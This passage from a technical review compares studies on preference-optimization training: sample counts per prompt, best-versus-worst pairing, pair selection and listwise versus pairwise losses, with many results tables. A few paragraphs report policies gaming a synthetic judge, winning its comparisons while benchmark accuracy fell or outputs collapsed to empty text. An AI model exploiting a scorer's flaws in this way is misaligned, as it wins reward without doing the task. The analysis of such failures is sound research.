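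All the online runs used N = 4, so the study has no online comparison either. In theory, going from two responses to four in RLOO cuts the sampling noise in the gradient to about a third if the number of prompts per step is fixed. Ahmadian and colleagues tested both values with RLOO in 2024, using equal numbers of steps and GPT-4 as the judge. From N = 2 to N = 4, the win rate rose by 3.7 points on one combination of model and dataset and by 1.9 on another, but fell by 3.9 on the third. The average win rate was 61.3% at N = 2 and 61.9% at N = 4, even though N = 4 used twice as many samples.

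The NVIDIA study tested at most four responses per prompt. *PILAF* (2025) included a pool of eight in a similar design, where one 8-billion-parameter reward model both labelled the pairs and scored the policies. In one baseline, the reward model labelled two plain samples per prompt. Another baseline sampled eight responses, selected the best and worst by the policy's own scores, β log ρ, and had the reward model label only those two. Both baselines used the same number of labels, but the second used four times as many samples.

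When the policy collected a large batch of data before each round of training, the rewards were almost identical, at −10.16 for two samples and −10.13 for eight. When it collected new pairs at every step, eight samples gave a lower reward than two (−5.54 against −4.96) but also less drift from the reference, with a KL divergence of 12.4 against 21.5. After the drift penalty, eight samples scored slightly higher, at −6.77 against −7.11. This is a small gain for four times the sampling. Selecting pairs by the judge's scores instead of the policy's might do better, but it requires more labels.

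### What a synthetic judge can show

A known judge can reveal small differences between algorithms, and because it is always available, it can also measure how much errors in a learnt reward model harm a policy. It cannot show whether people would like the policy's responses. If the same judge trains and scores a policy, a response that exploits a flaw in the judge counts as a success. Oh and colleagues found that policies trained against a weak judge could win more than 90% of comparisons with the starting model, according to that judge, while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by over 10 points.

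In comparisons of N, using a known judge probably makes large pools look better than they would with a faulty scorer. The earlier calculations on faulty scorers suggest that selecting from a larger pool increasingly picks out the scorer's errors, and a known judge has no errors by definition. The design may also undervalue longer lists, because extra responses help to average out the noise in human labels, whereas Nemotron's scores have no noise.

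Some gains carry over to other judges. NVIDIA later trained a 49-billion-parameter model in two online rounds, using the same family of losses but a different reward model. According to *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), the model's score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose from 69.1 to 88.1. NVIDIA did not compare values of N in that run.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), the most detailed later study with a fixed judge, keeps N at 2 throughout. Its 32-billion-parameter "gold" judge, trained on pairs of Reddit stories, agreed with readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The gold judge labelled data for smaller judges, which then guided policies through online DPO. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, replacing a 4-billion-parameter judge with a 14-billion one raised the policy's best gold Elo rating from 1,488 to 1,719. A smaller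 judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set did not reliably predict which judge would train the best policy. One judge with 79.2% agreement did better in training than a later version of itself with 82.3%.

The gold judge's own verdicts were fragile. In seven of eight settings, it gave higher peak ratings to policies trained by judges that answer directly than to policies trained by judges that reason first. When Raychev and colleagues asked a second, larger model to compare outputs from two of those settings, it preferred the direct judges' policies in only 42 of 80 cases, close to chance. In one of the two settings, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated checkpoint trained by the direct judge began with the same line.

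## Experiments on which responses to pair

Once a policy has generated N responses to each prompt and a reward model has scored them, testing another way of pairing them requires only another training run. Several teams have run such tests with DPO, and their conclusions seem to conflict. In one study, best-versus-worst pairs did much better than random ones. In another, the results from best-versus-worst pairs got worse at large N. A third concluded that most of DPO's benefit comes from the chosen response, almost regardless of what it is paired with.

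### Best-versus-worst pairs at large N

*Finding the Sweet Spot* trained four policies, starting from two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, one fine-tuned for the study and one instruction-tuned by the model's developers. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 instructions, and a reward model called ArmoRM scored the responses. Each run made one pass over one pair per prompt, so the numbers of prompts, pairs and updates stayed the same as N, the number of responses sampled per prompt, rose. The main test was AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares the policy's answers with those of an older version of GPT-4. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

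With best-versus-worst pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored as follows:

| N | Untrained | 2 | 5 | 20 | 60 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate | 23.8% | 31.9% | 45.2% | 46.9% | 43.0% | 43.1% | 42.0% |

Most of the benefit came from increasing N from 2 to 5, which improved all four policies by 0.9 to 13.4 points. Performance declined fairly mildly at larger N, and even the policy trained with N = 400 was far better than the one trained with N = 2.

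To see which responses caused the decline, the team sampled 200 per prompt and picked out seven: the highest- and lowest-scored, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. Seven responses form 21 pairs, and training each policy on each kind of pair gave 84 models. None ended up worse than its starting point. The pair at two standard deviations above and below the mean did best in most cases. A smaller set of runs on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with N = 400 shows the pattern:

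| Rejected response | Chosen: highest of 400 | Chosen: 2 SD above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| 2 SD below the mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| 1 SD below | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| At the mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| 1 SD above | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| 2 SD above | 28.4% | – |

The lowest-scored response and responses scored well above the mean are poor choices for the rejected response. Between those extremes, the choice matters much less. The paper describes rejecting a response two standard deviations below the mean as crucial, but when the highest-scored response was the chosen one, rejecting an average response instead lowered the result by only 0.9 points.

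The table also suggests that the harm comes from something about the lowest-scored responses themselves, rather than from very wide gaps saturating the loss. If scores are normally distributed, the highest and lowest of 400 lie about three standard deviations from the mean. Pairing the highest with a response two standard deviations below the mean then gives a gap of about five, as does pairing a response two above the mean with the lowest. Yet the first pairing scored 49.1% and the second 39.4%.

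The study does not report how much results vary between training seeds, but three of its runs are nearly repeats. With only 200 samples, the response closest to three or four standard deviations below the mean is usually the lowest one. Rejecting the response closest to three standard deviations below gave 44.1%, the one closest to four gave 43.6%, and the lowest gave 43.1%. These results are within one point of each other, so a difference of five or six points is probably not noise.

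The paper recommends using the best of all N responses as chosen and the lowest-scoring of five random samples as rejected. It describes the rejected response as a stand-in for a response two standard deviations below the mean. This is only loosely accurate, because for normally distributed scores the lowest of five averages 1.16 standard deviations below the mean and is two or more below in only 11% of cases. Judging by the table, the difference hardly matters. Under this rule, all four policies improved as N rose from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. With Skywork, a second reward model, that policy improved and then levelled off.

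When the highest-scoring response was used as chosen, the best result at N = 400 was 3.9 points above the study's own N = 5 run, but it required 80 times as many samples and scores (about 24 million instead of 300,000). It was only 0.9 points above the 48.2% that Meng and colleagues, whose set-up the study follows, had published for DPO with five responses.

### Chosen quality and the size of the gap

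Pan and colleagues tested their claim about chosen responses on an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had received only supervised fine-tuning. They used 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, a set of conversations written by volunteers. Each prompt had five responses, mostly from people or other models, and a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model ranked them from best to worst. They then fixed one response in the pair and varied the other. They measured performance by length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs. The model scored 12.7% before preference training.

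| Chosen / rejected | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low / worst | 25.8% | 15.2% |
| Medium / worst | 26.7% | 17.0% |
| High / worst | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| Best / worst | 36.5% | 20.9% |
| Best / low | 34.5% | 19.2% |
| Best / medium | 34.2% | 19.3% |
| Best / high | 33.6% | 19.6% |

Improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points on UltraFeedback, while worsening the rejected one from high to worst added 2.9. On UltraFeedback, scores on three of the five benchmarks (AlpacaEval 2, the knowledge test MMLU and the instruction-following test IFEval) fell steadily as the rejected response got better, although Pan and colleagues see no steady trend in the runs that varied the rejected response. The rejected response has a small effect, and best-versus-worst pairs had the highest AlpacaEval 2 score on both datasets.

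A wider gap usually comes with a better chosen response, so Pan and colleagues also built datasets that separate the two. Per point of reward, improving the chosen responses raised the win rate several times as much as widening the gap. With gaps held at about 3.5 reward points, raising the average score of the chosen responses by 2.2 points added 8.7 points to the win rate. With gaps of about 1.4, raising the average score by 3.0 added 7.1 points to the win rate. The most direct test of the gap changed only the rejected responses. Widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 added 1.4 points to the win rate, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 added 0.8.

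### Best-versus-worst, best-versus-random and random pairs

*RS-DPO* (Khaki, Li and colleagues, 2024) concluded that best-versus-worst and best-versus-random pairs perform differently, although Pan and colleagues cite it as showing that they perform alike. The experiment sampled 16 responses per prompt from a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, scored them with 6.9-billion-parameter reward models, and compared the two rules on the same responses. The evaluations were MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of ten, and 300 questions from the original AlpacaEval. The margins are standard errors.

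| Prompts | Pairs | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | None (starting model) | 5.12 | 60.2% ± 2.8 |
| 10,300 from Anthropic | Best versus worst | 5.34 | 72.5% ± 2.6 |
| 10,300 from Anthropic | Best versus random | 5.07 | 70.0% ± 2.6 |
| 12,193 from WebGPT | Best versus worst | 5.24 | 69.2% ± 2.7 |
| 12,193 from WebGPT | Best versus random | 5.04 | 69.9% ± 2.7 |

On MT-Bench, best-versus-worst scores higher both times, and best-versus-random falls slightly below the starting model. On AlpacaEval, the differences are 2.5 points in one direction and 0.7 in the other, well within the noise. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, and Sun and colleagues found that it fluctuated too much to guide their study. The results lean toward best-versus-worst at N = 16, but it would be fair to call the two rules similar.

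A later, larger comparison found a much wider difference. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected a response to each UltraFeedback prompt from each of 30 open-weight models, and a judge model graded the responses for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. Each selection rule picked one pair per prompt from this pool. The policy was again the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3. The table shows gains over the starting model in percentage points. GSM8K tests school mathematics and TruthfulQA tests resistance to common misconceptions.

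| Rule | Responses scored per prompt | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 7.7 | 4.6 |
| Best of 4 versus random | 4 | 3.7 | −0.1 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| Best versus worst of 30 | 30 | 2.2 | −1.6 | 15.0 | 28.9 | 11.1 |
| Predicted best versus worst (DRTS) | 2 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 14.3 | 25.9 | 12.7 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of 0.8 points in the mean as significant, so the lead of best-versus-worst pairs over random pairs is large, but it comes entirely from TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2. On GSM8K and IFEval, where a program checks the answers, random pairs did slightly better. Best-versus-random pairs from four responses did no better than random pairs, even though they used twice as many scores and their chosen responses were better.

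The last row is a rule the study introduces. It draws two random estimates of each response's score from a reward model that also estimates its own uncertainty. The rule takes the top response from one set of estimates and the bottom response from the other, and the judge scores only those two. This gave gains on all four benchmarks. Because the estimates are random, the rule doesn't always pick the most extreme responses, which may be why it avoided the loss on IFEval, although the study doesn't test that explanation.

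Two other rules in the study, both from research on finding the best option through repeated comparisons, found high-quality responses but paired them with each other. Their mean gains were only 2.3 and 1.6 points, less than for random pairs. This fits poorly with the view that the chosen response is nearly all that matters, even though the starting model and most of the prompts were the same as in the work by Pan and colleagues. The two findings could both hold if the gap between responses has to be large enough for the policy to learn which is better, but widening it further adds little. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, pairs of two top-scoring responses also did worst.

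### Penalising irrelevant differences

The two responses in a best-versus-worst pair usually differ in many ways that have nothing to do with quality, and DPO trains on all of them. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, therefore divide the reward gap by a measure of how different the responses are:

$$\text{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(\Delta r)-0.5}{e+p+1}.$$

Here Δr is the reward gap, e is the number of token edits needed to turn one response into the other, and p is the difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. ArmoRM's reward gaps are so small that the numerator is almost exactly Δr/4, so the rule picks the pair with the largest reward gap per unit of difference between the responses.

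The experiment used N = 5 responses per UltraFeedback prompt and applied both rules to the same responses. The table gives scores for best-versus-worst pairs first, then for the new rule. GPT-4o-mini was the judge for both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

| Policy | Source of the responses | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Itself | 22.4 → 22.4 | 16.7 → 16.1 |
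| Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | 15.5 → 17.4 | 10.4 → 11.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Itself | 22.8 → 24.8 | 18.9 → 20.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Mistral-7B | 19.4 → 21.7 | 16.0 → 16.6 |

The average gain is 1.6 points on AlpacaEval and 0.5 on Arena-Hard. That is a small improvement, but the samples and scores cost nothing extra. The new pairs had 11% to 16% less reward gap and needed 13% to 36% fewer edits. (Huang and Goyal report larger gains for pairs drawn from two different models, but there the baseline had one response from each model and the new rule chose among five from each. They acknowledge that this is not strictly fair.)

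An ablation on Llama-2-7B makes it hard to say which part of the formula helps. Leaving out the edit distance raised the AlpacaEval score to 24.0 and lowered Arena-Hard to 14.6. These opposite changes look like noise, and they are as large as the gains in the table. Leaving out the reward gap clearly hurt performance, cutting the AlpacaEval score to 14.8, not far above the untrained model's 12.6.

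Different pairs can also produce policies with nearly the same scores. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026), two selection rules shared only 15% of their pairs, but the resulting policies scored within 0.014 of each other on all three reported measures.

### Choosing pairs before labelling them

Apart from the predicted version of best-versus-worst, the rules so far need a score for every candidate. When people provide the labels, the team has to choose the pairs before labelling. Oh and colleagues compared random choice with one form of active selection in online DPO. The active method keeps the prompts on which the policy's responses are least predictable. Among those, it selects the pairs whose responses differ most in the policy's score, β log ρ. The policies had 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, and each combination of policy, judge and dataset was run with three seeds, the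 same number of labels and 625 training steps.

Random selection had the higher average win rate against the starting model in 17 of the 27 combinations, and active selection in the other 10. With judges from the GPT-5 family, the strongest in the study, random selection won all six comparisons by 3 to 19 points. When GPT-5 both trained and judged a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy, the win rate was 54.7% with random pairs and 49.0% with actively selected pairs, so active selection gave no improvement over the starting model. Active selection preserved general abilities slightly better in some settings, especially where runs with random selection were prone to collapse.

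The method's preference for large score differences may partly explain the problem. When the difference is large, the policy already separates the two responses, so a label that agrees with the policy adds little, and the DPO gradient for that pair is small. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that, for a fixed annotation budget, it was better to label pairs with small predicted reward margins. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) applies the same idea to selecting pairs from responses that already have scores. It multiplies each pair's reward gap by a factor that shrinks as the policy separates the pair more strongly.

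Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, had more success with a criterion derived from theory. Each candidate pair has a gradient, the direction in parameter space that would separate its two responses. A matrix Σ summarises the gradients of the pairs selected for labelling, and so records which directions the labels can inform. Let J be the expected reward minus the penalty for drift, π* the best policy and π̂ the policy trained on n labels. Up to constants,

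$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma^{\dagger}\big),$$

where I measures how strongly each direction affects the policy and Σ† is a generalised inverse of Σ. Han and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form, so the trace is a sensible quantity to minimise. Since nobody knows π* in advance, they calculate the matrices from the starting policy. The theory assumes noisy labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

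On film reviews, with GPT-2-large and 175 labels, this selection gave more reward for the same drift than arbitrary pairs. It also gave a higher win rate on Anthropic's dialogue data, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model and 50% or 60% of the 160,800 available pairs. The online runs by Oh and colleagues used roughly 10,000 labels and fresh responses. Neither the number of labels nor the online setting can explain the disagreement alone, and the two selection criteria are very different.

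### More prompts or more responses for the same labels

This trade-off depends on what counts as a label. If a label is a comparison of two responses, extra candidates need no extra labels, because a team can generate eight responses and still label only one pair. If a label is a score for one response, each extra candidate uses a label that could have gone to another prompt.

Song and colleagues got better results from four responses per prompt than from two when every response needed a score. But they used a listwise loss and took the extra responses from other models, so their result provides little evidence about pairs of a policy's own responses.

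The 60,000 random pairs in Melikidze and colleagues' study required 120,000 scores. The same number of scores would yield best-versus-worst pairs from 30 responses on only 4,000 prompts. Those 4,000 pairs might still work better than the 60,000, since policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with large predicted gaps did better than policies trained on all 60,000 random ones. Choosing pairs by predicted gap reduced only the labelling, because all 30 models still had to answer every prompt.

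Han and colleagues tested two designs, each using 175 judgements. One generated two responses to each of 1,000 prompts and labelled the 175 most informative pairs. The other generated eight responses to each of 175 prompts and labelled one pair from each. Each design beat its own baseline of arbitrary selection, but the researchers did not compare the two designs with each other.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) varied the number of responses per prompt in data used to test reward models, while keeping the number of simulated judgements fixed. With more responses, a reward model's test accuracy better predicted how well it would select the best of N responses. This benefit faded quickly when judgements were scarce. More responses did not significantly improve predictions of the results of PPO training.

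*DreamBoothDPO* (2025) trained an image generator with automatic scores. Cutting the images per prompt from 10 to 4 substantially reduced the gain, while cutting the prompts from 4,000 to 1,000 did little harm once the team added a second round of training. This suggests that the number of images per prompt mattered more than the number of prompts, although the budgets were unequal and the second round added compute.

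Sometimes labels are unnecessary. Melikidze and colleagues also tried always choosing the answer of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model over that of a 0.6-billion one, without scoring either. The mean gain was 13.7 points, the highest in their DPO comparison, but the method did much worse with two other pairwise losses. Huang and Goyal used models closer in strength, always preferring Gemma-2-9B to Mistral-7B. Training on these pairs lowered Llama-3.2-1B's AlpacaEval score from 14.2% to 10.3%, while training on the same pairs with a reward model's labels raised it to 20.0%. The reward model's labels differed from the fixed order in about 30% of cases.

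### Why the studies disagree

Studies disagree about best-versus-worst pairs partly because they used different values of N. Khaki and colleagues used 16 responses and Huang and Goyal used 5, both below the range where *Finding the Sweet Spot* reported a decline. The pool of 30 in *ActiveUltraFeedback* is harder to compare because its responses came from models of very different strength. The worst of those 30 can still be an ordinary, readable answer from a weak model, whereas the worst of 400 samples from one model may be an extreme outlier.

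The source of the responses probably explains much of the disagreement about rejected ones. In Pan and colleagues' data, the policy could learn a lot by imitation. Supervised fine-tuning on only the best UltraFeedback responses reached 35.8%, against 36.5% for DPO with best-versus-worst pairs, so the rejected responses added almost nothing. A policy has less to gain from imitating its own responses. When Khaki and colleagues fine-tuned on only the best of 16 responses to the Anthropic prompts, the AlpacaEval score stayed at 60.2%, while best-versus-worst pairs from the same responses reached 72.5%. The difference was only one point on the WebGPT prompts, so the pattern isn't reliable.

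On-policy data can also matter more than the pairing rule. Mixing in 10% on-policy responses raised one of Pan and colleagues' UltraFeedback results from 34.5% to 39.4%, a larger change than any they got by varying the rejected response. In Huang and Goyal's experiments, replacing Llama-2-7B's own responses with Mistral's lowered the result by 6.9 points under best-versus-worst pairing, and reselecting the pairs recovered only 1.9 points.

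The evidence on scorer quality is more limited. Khaki and colleagues used two reward models but tested best-versus-worst pairs with only one of them on each set of prompts. Oh and colleagues varied the judge much more, but with weaker judges their comparison often depended mainly on which runs collapsed. In one run with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy and a safety-trained reward model, responses averaged 206 characters at the start, but by step 500 every sampled response was empty. The reward model still scored the policy above its starting point more than 70% of the time.

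Judges more often err in the other direction and favour long answers. Khaki and colleagues did not correct their AlpacaEval results for length, so some of the gain from either rule could come from longer answers. The decline at large N in *Finding the Sweet Spot* has a different cause, since the uncorrected win rate fell from 47.9% at N = 5 to 42.0% at N = 400, a larger drop than in the length-corrected rate. Length may play a part in the DCRM results. Turning one response into another takes at least as many edits as the difference in their lengths, so the DCRM rule tends to avoid pairs of unequal length, much as the threshold in *Dr. SoW* does.

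Some selection rules also benefit from more training. Khaki and colleagues recommend keeping every pair whose reward gap exceeds a threshold. Their highest AlpacaEval score, 79.7%, came from training on 63,938 such pairs, while the best-versus-worst dataset had 10,300. Both runs made four passes over their data, so the first had about six times as many updates. When they reduced the larger datasets to as many pairs as there were prompts, they still found an advantage on MT-Bench. With a threshold that left 12,795 pairs, close to the size of the best-versus-worst dataset, the AlpacaEval score was 73.8%, only 1.3 points higher than with best-versus-worst.

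## Experiments comparing listwise and pairwise losses

Training on a single pair from N = 8 sampled responses leaves six scored responses unused. Switching to a listwise loss on all eight changes how the responses are compared and also puts four times as many through the gradient pass. Separating these two effects requires a third run that applies a pairwise loss to all eight responses.

In *LiPO* (2024), Liu, Qin and colleagues tested several ranking losses at different list sizes and favoured LambdaRank weighting and longer lists. But a longer list also means more responses per update, so a gain from length is little evidence about the loss.

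### Two responses or eight

*Ordinal Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024) compared pairwise and listwise losses using eight responses per prompt. The responses came from UltraFeedback and a fine-tuned Llama-3 model, and ArmoRM scored them. One run trained only on the pair formed by each prompt's best and worst responses. Four runs applied pairwise losses to all eight responses, and three applied listwise losses.

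Two of the listwise losses, ApproxNDCG and OPO, are new to this report. Both are designed to optimise NDCG, a standard measure of ranking quality. NDCG gives each response a gain of 2^r − 1, where r is its reward, divides the gain by log₂(1 + position), sums the results and divides the sum by its highest possible value. In the earlier example, the policy ranked the four responses C, A, D, B when the right order was A, D, C, B, which gives an NDCG of 0.84. Small changes in the policy's scores usually leave the ranking unchanged, so NDCG has no useful gradient. ApproxNDCG therefore smooths the positions, and OPO, which Zhao and colleagues propose, smooths the sorting.

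The table shows the average of four win rates against the starting model, two judged by reward models and two by GPT-4 Turbo.

| Loss | Responses in the loss | Mistral-7B | Qwen2-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best versus worst | 2 | 67.4 | 57.1 |
| DPO, best versus each of the rest | 8 | 79.2 | 58.1 |
| DPO, all pairs | 8 | 78.3 | 58.7 |
| SLiC (a hinge loss on all pairs) | 8 | 79.3 | 59.7 |
| LambdaRank | 8 | 80.7 | 58.8 |
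| Plackett–Luce | 8 | 79.4 | 58.2 |
| ApproxNDCG | 8 | 77.5 | 58.5 |
| OPO | 8 | 80.9 | 60.2 |

On the larger model, the four pairwise losses on eight responses averaged 79.4 and the three listwise losses averaged 79.2. Going from two responses to eight added 12 points, and using a listwise loss gave no further gain. On the smaller model, using all eight responses added less than 2 points, again with no clear difference between pairwise and listwise losses.

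OPO has the highest average on both models, though it leads LambdaRank by only 0.1 at 7B. Its success doesn't seem to come from approximating NDCG closely, since win rates tended to fall when Zhao and colleagues brought the smoothed NDCG closer to the true one.

All the runs used the same scored responses, learning rate and batch size. The team also tuned β, choosing 0.01 for the single pair and 0.05 for the rest on Mistral-7B, and 0.1 for every loss except SLiC (0.05) on Qwen2-0.5B. The lowest value they considered was 0.01, so the single pair might have done even better on Mistral-7B with a smaller β. The runs did not all use the same number of responses in the gradient pass, which is the main difference between the first row and the others.

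The single pair also differs in that it always rejects the worst response, while the other losses spread the rejection over several. Averaging the DPO loss of the best response against each of the other seven equals the expected loss of a best-versus-random pair. A run on one such pair per prompt would therefore have had the same average gradient as the second row with a quarter of the responses, and would have shown whether the 12 points came from using more responses or from rejected responses that were less bad. Zhao and colleagues suspect that very bad responses make poor negatives, but the pairing experiments support this only weakly, since best-versus-worst pairs usually did at least as well as best-versus-random ones for pools of this size.

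The 12-point gain is also hard to reconcile with the controlled experiment by Sun and colleagues, where using four responses instead of two with the same loss barely changed the result.

### Contrasting two sets

Plackett–Luce needs a full ranking, which a noisy scorer will often get partly wrong. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, need only a set of good responses, P, and a set of bad ones. With u_i = β log ρ(y_i) as before, their loss, MPO, is

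$$L_{\text{MPO}}=-\log\frac{\sum_{i\in P}e^{u_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{u_j}}.$$

With one response in each set, this is the DPO loss. With more, the loss can approach zero even if only one of the good responses becomes more likely, because the numerator is a sum over the good responses and one large term can make it large. The gradient that raises each good response's u is proportional to its current e^u, so it is largest for the good response with the highest u.

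A weighted version splits the responses at their mean reward and adds to each u_i α times that response's distance from the mean. The main text uses the absolute distance, while the detailed algorithm in the appendix uses the signed distance. The two distances differ only for the bad set, the responses below the mean. In the example, A to D have rewards of 0.9, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.575. With α = 5, the absolute version puts 73% of the downward push at the first step on B, the worst response, and 27% on C. The signed version reverses these shares and makes the total push much weaker.

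Gupta and colleagues support using more responses with a theorem about bias in an attribute of the responses, such as length. They define bias as the gap between the trained policy's average attribute and the average over all acceptable responses. With n preferred responses per prompt, the expected bias is at most σ/√n, where σ bounds the attribute's standard deviation.

The proof is essentially the formula for the standard error of a mean. It assumes that the preferred responses are independent draws from the acceptable ones, and that the policy ends up with the same average attribute as its training examples. It does not use the MPO loss, so it would apply equally well to supervised fine-tuning on n good answers. It also does not account for errors on different prompts partly cancelling. With this cancellation, the error in the overall average depends on the total number of preferred responses,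 so four responses to each of 1,000 prompts are no better than one response to each of 4,000. If a reward model picks longer responses, the preferred responses are not independent draws, and a larger n will not remove that bias.

The experiments are more informative. In the offline test, on UltraFeedback's four responses per prompt, the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates were:

| Loss | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
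|---|---|---|
| DPO | 16.6 | 16.9 |
| InfoNCA | 14.8 | 15.9 |
| MPO, one good response against the rest | 15.2 | 17.3 |
| MPO | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| MPO, weighted | 20.3 | 20.1 |

InfoNCA trains the policy to match shares computed from the rewards, like the KL form that Sun and colleagues used. It used more responses than DPO but did worse on both models, so using more responses doesn't guarantee a gain. Comparing one good response with all the others did about as well as DPO, whereas a similar design produced nearly all of the improvement in the study by Zhao and colleagues. On Arena-Hard, the weighted version scored about the same as DPO (12.8 against 12.7 on Mistral, and 18.5 for both on Llama).

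The larger gains in the paper come from on-policy responses, where MPO reached 49.0% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and DPO reached 40.3%. These two results aren't directly comparable, because Gupta and colleagues took the DPO figure from Meng and colleagues and used a different reward model for their own run. MPO's result is only 0.8 points higher than the 48.2% that Meng and colleagues published for DPO with ArmoRM's scores.

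Two smaller tests on Mistral-7B come closer to separating the causes of the gain. In the first, MPO trained on a quarter of the data had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO trained on half. MPO used four responses per prompt and DPO used two, so both runs computed gradients on the same number of responses, but MPO needed fewer prompts. In the second, MPO was ahead at every point when both methods had the same training time. These results are decent evidence that extra computation does not explain the whole gain, but they cover only one model and one benchmark, and the main text does not describe how the team tuned either method.

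### Training on sixteen responses at once

Losses on whole groups use a lot of memory. To update a network, a program normally keeps the intermediate results of its calculation (the activations) for every response in the loss until the gradient pass is over. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *GroupDPO*, avoid this by using the fact that each of these losses depends on the policy only through the N scores u_i. By the chain rule,

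$$\nabla L=\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i\,\nabla u_i,\qquad c_i=\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i}.$$

A first pass computes all the scores without keeping activations, and the program calculates the coefficients c_i from them. A second pass processes the responses one at a time, treating each c_i as a constant. This requires one extra forward pass, but the gradient is the same as before and peak memory hardly depends on N. Splitting a group of 16 into separate good–bad pairs would also save memory, but it would create 64 pairs and require processing 128 responses instead of 16. In a small test with low-precision arithmetic, the new gradients had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 with the ordinary ones.

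This let Leng and colleagues compare four losses at sizes where the ordinary implementation ran out of memory. All four split the responses into a good half and a bad half and ignore the order within each. The all-pairs loss averages the DPO loss over every good–bad pair. The margin loss applies the DPO loss once, to the difference between the two halves' mean scores. The softmax loss compares each good response with all the bad ones together and gives more weight to bad responses that the policy still favours. The fourth loss is unweighted MPO.

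A reward model ranked the responses, which came from 16 other models with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters. Each run made one pass over the same prompts in batches of 128, taking 1,139 steps. The table gives averages over benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and instruction following.

| Starting model | Random pair | Best versus worst | Margin | MPO | All pairs | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
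| Gemma 3 4B, N = 16 | 32.8 | 31.7 | 32.0 | 32.3 | 31.8 | 32.8 |
| OLMo 3 7B, N = 16 | 48.5 | 50.5 | 51.2 | 51.7 | 52.0 | 50.9 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, N = 8 | 56.5 | 58.4 | 57.5 | 58.8 | 59.6 | 58.4 |

The random pairs take one response from each half. Leng and colleagues conclude that group losses consistently beat single pairs, which is true of the OLMo models but not of Gemma's average. The gain is also much smaller over best-versus-worst pairs than over random pairs. On the 7B model, the four group losses average 3.0 points more than random pairs and 1.0 more than best-versus-worst pairs. On the 32B model, the leads are 2.1 and 0.2 points.

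The group runs had a large advantage in computation. With the same prompts and steps, training on all 16 responses per prompt puts about 2.3 million responses through the gradient pass, while training on one pair per prompt puts through about 290,000. No pairwise run used the same amount of computation as the group runs.

Leng and colleagues attribute the all-pairs gain to reduced noise. The expected gradient from one randomly chosen pair of good and bad responses equals the all-pairs gradient, so using every pair keeps the average update the same and removes the noise from the random choice. But the 64 pairs contain only 16 responses, so most of the noise falls by a factor of about 8. Using one random pair from each of eight times as many prompts would achieve the same reduction and also average out differences between prompts. This argument therefore does not favour larger groups when prompts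 are plentiful.

The paper's sweep over N used the OLMo 3 7B model. Each loss used the β that had worked best for it at N = 16. The N = 2 column gives the random-pair result at the same β, since all four losses reduce to DPO when each half has one response.

| Loss | β | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 2 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 51.7 | 52.0 |
| Softmax | 2 | 48.5 | 50.9 | 51.8 | 50.9 |
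| MPO | 5 | 46.5 | 49.4 | 50.9 | 51.7 |
| Margin | 15 | 43.3 | 45.4 | 49.8 | 51.2 |

Increasing N to 8 gives most of the benefit. The steep rise for the margin loss is partly due to the choice of β, since β = 15 works well at N = 16 but poorly at N = 2, where β = 2 scores 5.2 points higher.

### How much depends on β and the likelihood term

All the results so far from *GroupDPO* include an extra term in the loss, the negative log-likelihood of the good responses. It is a supervised loss like the one Gui and colleagues added on the best response. The next table shows what happens on OLMo 3 7B at N = 16 without this term, as well as the effect of β. (Scores here are averages per token, so the values of β are much larger than in ordinary DPO.)

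| Loss | β = 2 | β = 5 | β = 10 | β = 15 | β = 2, no likelihood term, best checkpoint | The same, final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 48.5 | 46.5 | 44.3 | 43.3 | 45.8 | 45.6 |
| Margin | 49.8 | 50.4 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 42.2 | 2.1 |
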